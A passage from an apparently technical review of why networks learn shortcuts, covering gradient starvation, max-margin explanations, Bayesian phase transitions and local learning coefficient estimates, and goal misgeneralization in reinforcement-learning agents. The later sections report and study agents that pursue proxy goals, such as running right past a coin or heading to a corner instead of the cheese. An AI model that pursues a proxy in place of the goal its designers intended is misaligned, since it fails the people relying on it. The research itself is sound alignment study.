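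Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, shifted the focus from a feature's frequency to its strength. Their simplest example has two classes of points on a plane, arranged in interlocking crescents. When no straight line separates the crescents, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), other common regularisation methods or a different optimiser.

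Their main theorem makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The network is so wide that its output stays a nearly linear function of its parameters.
- There are two classes, and training uses cross-entropy with weight decay.
- Two features of unequal strength are weakly coupled, with each one belonging almost entirely to its own group of examples.

A "feature" here is a direction in the network's internal representation of the training set, and it may not match anything a person would name. Under these conditions, strengthening the stronger feature still reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

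This result concerns where training ends rather than the path it takes. A linear model trained with cross-entropy and weight decay has a single best setting of its weights, which gradient descent eventually approaches from any starting point. That setting is also the most probable one for a Bayesian learner with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, because such a prior penalises large weights in the same way as weight decay. This form of starvation can therefore appear in a posterior too, where it would come from the prior rather than from the local learning coefficient.

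### Penalising confident outputs

As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs, which they call spectral decoupling:

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right) + \frac{c}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2$$

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. A network can lower its loss on a difficult example either by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature makes the network overconfident on all the examples where that feature works, so the penalty favors learning a new one. In the mathematical analysis, the penalty removes the coupling between examples, and the strength of one feature no longer affects the response to the other.

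The penalty wouldn't help in the logistic example above. Every data point there has the two features in the same proportion, so weights that start at zero stay in a 4 to 1 ratio under any loss that depends only on the margin. The penalty only helps when data points differ in this proportion, as they do on the crescents, where it restored the curved boundary.

Spectral decoupling gave big improvements in the larger experiments, with some caveats. One experiment used handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label about 85% of the time in training but 10% in testing. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, a network relying on shape alone could reach at most 75% accuracy. On the test, ordinary training reached 23.7% and spectral decoupling 68.4%, close to the 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. But the experimenters chose their settings by looking at the test data,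 and they say the result should be taken only as a sign of what the method can do.

The penalised network had still learned the colours. On coloured pictures with the digits removed, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network's, but it was far less confident, which let shape override colour when both were present. This fits the idea that the penalty lets other features develop. The penalty also reduced accuracy on the training data from 91.1% to 70.0%, below what colour alone would have given.

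Pezeshki and colleagues tested a modified penalty on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. With this penalty, accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell by three points. They had tuned the penalty's four settings for this worst-group accuracy.

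### Is the preference for large margins to blame?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also attribute shortcut learning to cross-entropy, but propose a different mechanism, in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They studied a linear model with 1,000 training examples and 300 inputs. One input was the intended feature, which always gave the right label. Another was a shortcut that was right 90% of the time but ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise.

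The model fitted the training data perfectly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. But its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, and it was still worse than guessing after 50,000 passes through the training data. On new examples, it got about 90% right where the shortcut worked and about 30% right where the shortcut failed. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise. The exceptions therefore produced a strong training signal, but it led largely to memorisation instead of learning the intended feature.

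Puli and colleagues explain this with a known result about gradient descent. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, training with cross-entropy gradually turns its weights towards the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights. The intended feature needs a weight of 1 to give a margin of 1, while the shortcut needs only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum instead of 1. A model that uses the shortcut can therefore add the weights needed to memorise a few exceptions and still have a smaller sum. They prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than examples, so an excess of parameters can't be the whole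 explanation.

They also object to the starvation theory because spectral decoupling fixes the problem even in their linear task, which violates the theory's assumption that each feature belongs almost entirely to its own group of examples. They suggest instead that spectral decoupling works because its penalty pushes all examples towards the same margin. A shortcut can't produce equal margins, because it raises the margin where it works and lowers it where it fails. They prove that when there are fewer input dimensions than examples, a linear classifier with exactly equal margins must use only the intended feature.

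This explanation is convincing for the linear task, and it predicts that other losses that discourage unequal margins should also work. Puli and colleagues tried three more, and all of them beat ordinary training on worst-group accuracy in two image datasets and one dataset of online comments. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 70.8% with ordinary training, 80.5% with spectral decoupling and between 75.9% and 78.6% with the three others, averaged over only two seeds.

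Their CelebA results also suggest that the earlier improvement was partly due to a weak baseline. With careful tuning, ordinary training reached 72.8% accuracy on the worst group, up from 40.4%, and spectral decoupling reached 81.4%. Changing just the learning rate and weight decay shifted ordinary training's accuracy on that group by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing.

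I don't think the two theories are as far apart as the objection implies.

 

In the logistic example, the max-margin solution is exactly the 4-to-1 mixture that training follows from the first step. The margin account describes the solution that training slowly approaches, while starvation explains why the weak feature grows so slowly.

### How starvation differs from posterior preference

Unlike the posterior's preference for simpler solutions, starvation doesn't need a difference in complexity. The two features in the logistic example differ only in strength, which doesn't affect the local learning coefficient. A strong but complex feature could even starve a weak and simple one. The accounts therefore make different predictions:

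| Change | Posterior preference | Gradient starvation | Preference for large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different loss function | Matters only through the loss gap, the complexity gap or the prior | Matters if it changes how quickly the signal fades | Matters if it favours equal margins |
| More steps on the same data | No change, since the posterior has no training time | Very slow improvement | No lasting improvement near the max-margin solution |
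| More data with the same share of exceptions | A switch at the critical sample size | Little change in the average signal | Improvement once there are too many exceptions to memorise |
| More data in an exact tie | A stronger preference for the simpler solution | No change | No change |

Changing the loss doesn't always help. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also analysed the hinge loss, which keeps the gradient at full strength until the margin reaches 1, then sets it to zero. Training is much faster, but if the logistic example used hinge loss with small steps, the weak feature's weight would permanently stop growing at about 0.06.

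Spectral decoupling could in principle distinguish starvation from posterior preference. Its penalty depends only on the network's outputs, so it is equal for two solutions that give the same outputs on every training example. If adding the penalty still changed which of the two a network learned, the cause would have to be the path of training. The published experiments don't provide this test. Even on the crescents, the straight and curved boundaries give different margins, so the penalty itself favours one of them.

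Longer training gives mixed evidence for starvation. Tu and colleagues found that BERT improved on word-overlap exceptions late in training, which fits a weak signal that slowly accumulates. Models trained on the crescents and the linear task showed no such recovery. But improvement that grows with the logarithm of training time would be hard to detect in any practical run, so these failures don't rule out starvation.

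Researchers also disagree about the effect of exceptions. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that learning the shortcut thoroughly can help a capable model generalise, because the examples that fit the shortcut stop producing gradients while the exceptions keep producing large ones. If the shortcut fits 90% of examples, each exception's gradient is at least nine times as large as that of an example that fits. But exceptions are nine times rarer, so the total signal for the intended feature is still weaker than it would be without the correlation, as in the Boolean tasks of Qiu and colleagues. Any benefit must therefore depend on something this calculation leaves out.

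Some networks also lose features they had already learned. Starvation alone doesn't explain this, because the weak weight in the logistic example never shrinks. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that image networks encode the shortcut mostly in earlier layers and forget the intended feature mostly in later ones. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, the shortcut first competes with the intended feature and eventually suppresses it.

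### Tests in language models

Research on language models uses "gradient starvation" for several different effects. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses it for a problem in a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If every answer in the group fails, every reward equals the average and the model gets no training signal, but no feature has crowded out another. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the term to common, easy words that take up most of the training signal before a model learns rare, informative ones. This is plausible early in training, but under cross-entropy the easy words' gradients should fade once the model predicts them confidently.

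In the most detailed test, Zhao and Du (*Syntax vs. Semantics*, 2026) studied how transformers learn to link a variable in code to the place that defines it. In their mechanism, attention divides a fixed total weight among the earlier words or symbols. If an attention head puts nearly all its weight on a symbol such as "=", the gradient for attending to the right variable is proportional to the little weight that variable gets. A score difference of 5 between the two leaves the variable less than 1% of the weight, and a difference of 10 leaves about 0.005%. Unlike in the original theory, this gradient can vanish while the model's answer is still wrong.

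In small transformers, the gradients for variables stayed low at first despite the high loss, then rose sharply. The models learned the links sooner when Zhao and Du blocked the gradients from syntax symbols, and later when they added noise to the variables' gradients. These interventions are better evidence of competition than the timing alone. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with public training checkpoints, the gradient's alignment with the links was near zero early on, spiked at about step 5,000 and rose steadily from step 20,000, so the competition had delayed learning rather than prevented it.

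They also fine-tuned larger models with an extra loss that rewards attention to the right variable. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at filling in missing Python variables from 33.5% to 36.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 34.3%. But the extra loss directly trains the model's attention, so it would probably help even if starvation weren't the original problem. Syntax symbols also aren't quite shortcuts, because a model has to learn them to predict code.

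In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with two preference-based methods on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. They put misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no method was best in every setting. The three methods differ in more than their loss functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate starvation, but it gives little reason to expect that changing the objective alone will reliably prevent shortcuts in language models.

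## Does gradient descent follow the Bayesian phases, and what can hold it in one?

The free energy formula describes a posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent. To connect the two, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever a training run moves rapidly from one phase to another, there is also a sample size at which the posterior switches between the same two phases.

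The hypothesis doesn't imply that every Bayesian transition will appear in training, or that the two will happen at matching times. It mainly rules out jumps to a solution that both fits better and is simpler. Constants aside, the posterior favours such a solution at every sample size, so there is no Bayesian transition to it.

### Polygons in training

Chen and colleagues tested this on the small network whose solutions form polygons. They trained it on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes and estimated the local learning coefficient λ during training. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched known polygons, and each sudden fall in loss came with a jump in the estimated λ, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

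They had to encourage these transitions by starting the runs close to a simple square solution, so that the network would pass through several phases. Even then, only about a quarter of 30 runs made a transition. They also started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at 100 examples, and again the plateaus with lower loss had higher estimates of λ. Across both experiments, they list eight kinds of transition. Their free energy calculations suggest a Bayesian antecedent for six of them and are inconclusive for the other two.

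The timing matches much less well. Some polygons have a variant that outputs a small constant for an input they otherwise ignore. The first two sample sizes below are Chen and colleagues' own, and the third follows from their losses and coefficients:

| Transition | Sample size at which the posterior switches | Seen in training on 1,000 examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Square variant to pentagon | about 380 | yes |
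| Pentagon to hexagon | about 600 | no |
| Pentagon to pentagon variant | about 1,600 | yes |

By the formula, a Bayesian learner with those 1,000 examples would favour the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1, but no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. It would also favour the plain pentagon over its variant by about 30 to 1, yet some runs left the pentagon for the variant. Both results are consistent with the hypothesis, which only requires the Bayesian switch to exist at some sample size. The hypothesis can therefore be true and still be of little use for predicting where a particular training run will end up.

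### Estimating λ near a trained solution

The evidence for opposing staircases depends on estimates of λ, so it matters how good they are. The method of Lau and colleagues starts at a trained solution w* and takes many small random steps around it. Each step combines the loss gradient on a small batch, a pull back towards w*, and some random noise. The estimate compares the average loss along this walk with the loss at w*:

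$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\text{average of } \ell_n(w_t) - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

In an ordinary model with d parameters, noise of the prescribed strength raises the loss by about (d log n)/(2n) on average, so the estimate is d/2, which is the correct value. A parameter that can vary without affecting the loss adds nothing to the estimate.

The walk often moves into a different phase with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. To get usable values for their polygons, Chen and colleagues ran ten walks from each one and discarded any walk in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the polygon. They also chose the step size by hand, using steps 100 times smaller for the simplest polygons than for the most complex. The resulting estimates were 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.9 for its variant and 9.0 for the hexagon, compared with exact values of 7, 8.5 and 8.5.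 They couldn't tune the walks this way during training, because they didn't know in advance which polygon a run would visit.

Errors of this size can shift a predicted transition by hundreds of examples. The figure of 380 examples for the square variant assumes a complexity gap of 2. The complexity estimate for that variant, 5.8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, implies a gap of about 1.2, which would put the switch at about 240 examples. Moving the estimate by one standard deviation either way would put the switch at about 540 or about 20.

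The estimates can also be misleading when a parameter matters only slightly. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 and got estimates below the theoretical value of one half per coefficient. A likely reason is that the walk moves freely along a coefficient whose effect is too small to detect. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, the twentieth power is always below one millionth. The paper instead argues that different polynomials can become identical when the inputs cover a limited range, which can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients.

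For most networks nobody knows the true λ, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar models. They did this with ResNet18, an image classifier, changing one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all gave lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. The posterior doesn't depend on any of these settings. So even where gradient descent favours simple solutions, how strongly it does so depends partly on training settings that the Bayesian account leaves out.

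### An early phase that generalises

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a larger network trained on fresh data at every step, which makes the comparison with a Bayesian learner fairer. Each training sequence contains 16 input-output pairs. Each input is eight numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The weights stay the same throughout a sequence and are its hidden "task", which comes from a fixed list. The transformer has to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it.

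One solution is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the weights from the pairs and works for any task. The other is to memorise the list and judge which of its tasks best fits the pairs so far. Memorising gives a lower training loss for any finite list, because it uses the fact that no other tasks occur, but it does badly on new tasks. As the list gets longer, this advantage in loss shrinks and the memorising solution should become more complex.

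Carroll and colleagues therefore expected three patterns. With a short list, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, so the network should go straight to it. With a medium list, it should approach ridge regression first and leave it later. With a long list, it should reach ridge regression and stay there for a very long time.

Their networks behaved this way. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised. The rise began at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128. With 362 tasks or more, the networks ended near ridge regression. The estimated λ of the memorising solution also rose with the number of tasks, and passed that of ridge regression at around the number where this fall and rise in error appeared.

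This evidence has some gaps. The estimated λ of the memorising solution stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which surprised Carroll and colleagues and may mean the trained networks only approximate that solution. They also had to take λ for ridge regression from networks trained on very long lists, even though λ depends on the data source. The main results come from one run per list length, all with the same starting weights.

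They also used the formula to predict only the general pattern. The network with 128 tasks turned away from ridge regression after about 15 million sequences. For a hypothetical complexity gap of 1,000, the formula would put the switch there only if the loss gap were about 0.001 per sequence. Measuring both gaps and comparing the predicted turning points with the observed ones would be a much stricter test.

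In this experiment the network generalises in its early, simple phase, and more training makes it worse on new tasks. The opposite happened on Waterbirds. So even if networks do learn simple solutions first, whether that is good or bad depends on which solution is simple.

### Steps are not examples

In the free energy formula, n is the number of independent examples. Carroll and colleagues drew 1,024 new sequences at each step, for a total of 153.6 million, so n rose in proportion to the number of steps. Chen and colleagues trained their networks for 225,000 steps on the same 1,000 examples, so n never exceeded 1,000, and a Bayesian learner would not change after the first pass.

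Counting every pass as new data anyway would amount to raising the probability of the observed labels to a higher power. Levine describes a general version with an adjustable power β, where β = 0 gives the prior and large values concentrate the posterior on the parameters that fit the training set best. Counting 4,500 passes this way would mean β = 4,500, and the learner would put almost no weight on simplicity. Long training on a fixed dataset may resemble this, but that is only an analogy.

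Training for 100 passes over 1,000 examples takes the same number of steps as one pass over 100,000, but may give a very different network. An experiment can separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more data by varying the number of distinct examples with the number of steps fixed, then varying the number of steps with the examples fixed. Tu and colleagues' results with BERT suggest that extra passes matter, and Marty and colleagues' results with coloured digits suggest that extra examples do too.

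### Four reasons for staying in a phase

A network that keeps using a shortcut may have too little data, so that a Bayesian learner would use the shortcut too. The shortcut and the intended solution may also be exactly tied. In both cases, gradient descent can match the posterior.

In the other two cases, a Bayesian learner would already have left the shortcut. In one, a barrier separates the shortcut from the intended solution, so every route between them first goes through parameters with higher loss. Barriers don't affect the posterior, which covers the whole parameter space at once, but gradient descent needs the random noise from its small batches to cross them. In the other, a route goes downhill all the way, but its gradient is so close to zero that training hardly moves along it, as in gradient starvation.

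Each explanation predicts a different response to changes in training:

| Reason for staying | What the posterior favours | What should end it | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The shortcut | More examples from the same source | More passes over the same data |
| Exact tie | The simpler solution | Enough shortcut-breaking examples | More examples from the same source |
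| Barrier | The intended solution | More noise, such as smaller batches | A moderate increase in training time |
| Vanished gradient | The intended solution | Much longer training, or a loss that keeps the signal strong | Smaller batches |

A tie is the easiest to check. Researchers can train a second network on data where only the intended feature works, then compare both networks' losses on fresh examples from the original source. It is a tie if the losses are equal on every example.

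If the intended solution has the lower loss, the next step is to restart training from it on the original dataset with some added noise. If the network drifts back to the shortcut, too little data is a likely explanation. If it stays, the test is inconclusive, because a barrier can hold a network in the intended solution as well as in the shortcut.

A barrier and a vanished gradient are harder to tell apart, since the loss is flat and the average gradient is small in both cases. One difference is how long the wait lasts. Levine gives an exact formula for a network that multiplies its input by two matrices, with no nonlinear steps. Such a network learns each pattern linking inputs to outputs separately. If a pattern has strength s in the data and the network has so far learned strength a, then

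$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where τ sets the time scale. When a is close to zero it hardly grows, so the loss stays flat for a while. But the wait depends only on the logarithm of the starting value. Starting at one millionth instead of one thousandth, with s = 1, only doubles the time the network needs to learn half of the pattern. The wait is also much the same in every run with the same starting weights.

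Waiting times at a barrier are far more variable. In the standard theory, the average wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the noise strength. If that ratio is 20, doubling the noise shortens the average wait by a factor of about 22,000. Crossings also happen at random, so identical networks trained with different random batches should cross the barrier at very different times.

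The missing transition from pentagon to hexagon is a good case for these tests. The 1,000 examples were more than enough for the posterior to switch, and the two losses aren't tied. Chen and colleagues suggest that a barrier or a long distance separates the two solutions, or that the transition is merely rare. A vanished gradient could also explain it. The pentagon leaves one output switched off, and small changes to that output's weights don't affect the loss, so those weights get no gradient. Smaller batches wouldn't help either, because the gradient is zero on every example. (The output can't always be stuck, since some runs reached the pentagon variant, in which it is on.)

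### Measuring escape rates

Lakkapragada tried to predict waiting times from free energy using the Arrhenius equation, which chemists use to calculate the speed of reactions. The main experiment used 500 small networks, trained to add numbers modulo 53 on a fixed 40% of all possible pairs. Of these, 168 first memorised their training pairs and later generalised to the rest. Lakkapragada compared the logarithm of the time between these two stages with the change in free energy.

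The paper found a trend that it describes as consistent with the hypothesis, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in waiting times. The direction of the trend is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines the change as the energy before minus the energy after, but then treats it as negative when the energy falls. The analysis leaves out the 332 networks that never generalised, some of which may have had the longest waits.

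A second experiment used 60 of the polygon networks and was inconclusive. The trend sloped upwards with one method of detecting transitions and downwards with another.

A bigger problem is that the Arrhenius equation depends on the height of the barrier, while the experiments measured only the difference between the solutions on either side of it. A network may have to cross a high barrier even to reach a slightly better solution. Lakkapragada leaves estimating barrier heights to future work, so the experiments don't yet test whether barriers explain how long a network stays in a phase.

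### What nobody has proved

The Bayesian account doesn't easily explain one result from Carroll and colleagues. In theory, a network trained on any finite list of tasks should eventually settle on the memorising solution. But networks trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge regression, even though training had converged. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may be too small to memorise so many tasks, may need more training, or may have lost their ability to change. It's also possible that gradient descent follows a different rule from the posterior. Their analysis couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

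There is also no general theorem linking transitions in training to transitions in the posterior. Levine's "opposing staircases" problem concerns such a link in deep linear networks. If their weights start small, these networks learn the strongest pattern first and then the others in order of strength, so the loss falls in steps, with a plateau before each new pattern. Mathematicians can already describe this staircase exactly. The problem is to prove or refute that a suitable measure of complexity rises as the loss falls.

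Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the usual λ doesn't exist, so the problem includes finding a replacement. Levine suggests measuring the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For the loss a² − b² near zero, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, which gives an exponent of 1. Levine proposes running Lau and colleagues' estimator along a simulated staircase as a first check.

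Even a proof that complexity rises at each step wouldn't show that complexity determines the order in which the network learns patterns. Suppose two patterns add about the same complexity, but one is half as strong as the other. The weaker pattern reduces the loss by a quarter as much, so a Bayesian learner needs a little over four times as many examples before using it, while gradient descent takes about twice as long to learn it. Both learn the stronger pattern first, but gradient descent does so because that pattern produces a stronger training signal.

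## Do reinforcement-learning agents pass through proxy goals on the way to the intended one?

To find out whether agents pass through a proxy goal, researchers have to follow the same agents throughout training. Most experiments on goal misgeneralization instead compare finished agents that trained on different mixtures of levels. These comparisons show how much evidence against the proxy an agent needs to learn the intended goal by the end of training, but not how it behaved earlier.

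### Moving the coin and the cheese

When the coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, the reward doesn't distinguish going right from getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by training additional agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin in tests, and doing it in more levels helped further. If these agents had the paper's usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

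Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level responded to it a little. An agent running right will sometimes hit a randomly placed coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The real agents missed it somewhat less often.

The researchers found a similar pattern in mazes, where the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. Mice that trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained separate agents with the cheese placed anywhere within regions of different sizes around the corner. Larger regions helped, but agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though location no longer showed exactly where the cheese was.

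In another maze, the agent could not rely on position and learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

One agent can also contain two different proxies. In the CoinRun agent, the actor, which chooses moves, learned to go right, while the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor, learned to assign high value to the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued through the wall in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

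In a fourth game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. The agents were trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested them with twice as many keys as chests, the agents detoured to collect every key, although half were useless. The researchers suggest that agents learn a proxy more easily when it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback than the intended goal, but they didn't measure either property.

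*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) reports a similar remedy. In a gridworld with monsters, more varied training restored the intended goal.

### When near-optimal training permits the proxy

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize these failures in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level is one layout of a game. It is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the usual corner. It is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. Distinguishing levels are therefore the equivalent of shortcut-breaking examples. They make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets afterwards.

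The first theorem covers ordinary training, which optimizes for the highest average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy everywhere, and after training its return is more than βC below the best.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the policy's average loss in training is at most α. For example, if α and ε are both 1%, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training. If C is 0.9 and all later levels are distinguishing, it then loses more than 0.9.

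This shows that a policy pursuing the proxy goal can be near-optimal in training, but not that training leads to such a policy. Which near-optimal policy an agent learns depends on its inductive bias, which the theorem omits by design.

The second theorem assumes that training aims to minimize worst-case regret instead of maximizing average return. The worst case for each policy is the mixture of levels, chosen by an adversary, that gives it the highest regret. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level and has no regret on any mixture. Any policy within ε of this ideal has an average regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the later ones. It can still pursue the proxy, but only where doing so loses almost no return.

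In practice, the guarantee depends on developers being able to train on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and on the reward on those levels being correct. The use of regret also matters, because an adversary that selected levels only for low returns could fill training with levels on which even the best policy earns little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an agent can then still end up with the proxy goal.

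### How many distinguishing levels each method needs

The experiments compared training methods on three maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game. The experiments varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the finished agents on distinguishing levels.

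The standard method, domain randomization, trains on levels drawn at random from the mixture. The other two are meant to approximate the adversary. Robust prioritized level replay stores levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains on those. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels to produce similar ones.

Both methods need to estimate regret. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus its latest average return there. The researchers also tried an idealised estimate that solves each level to find the best possible return.

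| Training method | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | About 10% for the corner and for keys and chests, about 1% for the dish |
| Level replay | 1% or less for the corner |
| ACCEL with the practical estimate | 1% or less for the corner, but worse than domain randomization on keys and chests |
| ACCEL with exact best returns | 0.001% or less in all three games |

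The 10% figure is well above the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun, so neither figure is a general rule. The 10% figure also means that ordinary training can end with a policy that is clearly not the best available. An agent that ignores the cheese in the 5% of levels where it is away from the corner misses nearly 5% of the available reward.

Domain randomization generates new levels throughout training, so a longer run includes more distinguishing levels even when their share stays the same. If only their number mattered, training twice as long would roughly halve the share needed. On the dish game, much longer training made the agents only slightly more robust, which suggests that the number of distinguishing levels isn't the only thing that matters.

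ACCEL failed on keys and chests because of how it estimates regret. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return on them by luck. The agent's best past return is then far below the best possible one, so the estimated regret is small and ACCEL picks those levels too rarely. Replay also can't store a level that the generator never produces. With edits that could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when α was zero.

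The agents shifted gradually from one goal to the other as α increased. The researchers moved the cheese to each possible position in a single maze and recorded the agent's return. With a higher α or a more advanced method, the agent succeeded for a larger proportion of positions. An agent can therefore be somewhere between "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", as it was in Langosco and colleagues' mazes.

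### Free energy with regret in place of loss

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* follows agents over time and tries to explain the order in which their policies appear. It extends the Bayesian account of classifiers to agents. The account has to be modified because it uses the probability of the correct labels, and agents have no such labels.

The paper borrows a principle from control theory that treats the probability of an outcome as proportional to e raised to the power of minus its cost. The cost of one episode is the best expected return from its starting position minus the return the agent actually got. Averaged over episodes, this is the regret. The posterior for a policy with parameters w after n episodes is then

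$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto e^{-n\,G_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

where φ is the prior and $G_n(w)$ is the policy's estimated regret.

Most of those episodes come from earlier versions of the agent, which behaved differently from the new policy being evaluated. The estimate corrects for this by reweighting the episodes. If the earlier version had a probability of 0.1 of producing an episode and the new policy has a probability of 0.4, that episode counts four times. The environment's probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so calculating it requires only the two policies' action probabilities.

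The paper proves that, for large n, the free energy of a region R with its best setting at $w_R$ has the same form as before:

$$F_n(R) \approx n\,G_n(w_R) + \lambda_R \log n$$

Here λ describes the regret instead of the loss, but is otherwise unchanged. The posterior therefore favours a simpler proxy policy with more regret over the intended policy until the number of episodes reaches a critical value, n*, which satisfies n*/log n* = Δλ/ΔG, where Δλ and ΔG are the differences in λ and regret between the two policies.

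A classifier's loss on a rare exception grows as the classifier becomes more confident, but an agent's regret can't exceed the reward on offer. This affects how many exceptions the posterior needs. Suppose the complexity gap Δλ is 10 and the proxy loses a return of 1 on every distinguishing level. The posterior then needs about 65 distinguishing levels if they make up 10% of training, 91 if they make up 1%, and 117 if they make up 0.1%. In the classification example with the same complexity gap, the counts were 16, 13 and 12.

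The units of reward matter as well. Raising the reward for the cheese from 1 to 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies every regret by ten. In the 1% case above, this lowers n* from about 9,100 episodes to about 650. Unlike log loss, reward has no natural units, so a predicted n* for an agent depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### What the theorem assumes

The main assumption is that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. It can fail in a game of chance, where a lucky episode may earn more than the best policy earns on average.

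Proxy policies need a further condition, because a policy with avoidable regret isn't a global minimum. Near such a policy, the regret estimates of neighbouring policies must not vary too much from episode to episode, relative to the true difference in regret. The first assumption guarantees this only for optimal policies. For any other policy, the condition has to be verified, so n* is guaranteed to exist for a particular proxy only if the condition holds.

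The theorem also requires the policy to be an analytic function of its parameters, which roughly means perfectly smooth. The network in the experiments uses ReLU units, which have a sharp corner at zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. That may make little practical difference, but the experiments are better understood as a test of whether real training resembles the theory.

### A mouse that heads for the corner first

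The experiments use a simplified version of the corner game. The grid is 13 × 13, with walls around the edge and no maze inside, which leaves 121 open cells. With probability 1 − α the cheese is in the top left corner, and with probability α it is in a random cell. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay, so a lower γ penalizes slow routes more. There are only 14,520 states, few enough to calculate every policy's regret exactly.

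When α was 0, the agents learned to go to the corner, even when the cheese was elsewhere. When α was 1, nothing favoured the corner, and none of the corner policies appeared. At values between 0 and 1, the agents went through a series of policies, with long plateaus separated by fairly rapid changes.

Every agent begins by moving at random. In the first phase, it moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees. In the second, it takes a shortest path to the corner, choosing one through the cheese if possible. In the third, it takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever the cheese is. The paper also lists a cruder version of the second phase, in which the agent heads for the corner and ignores the cheese.

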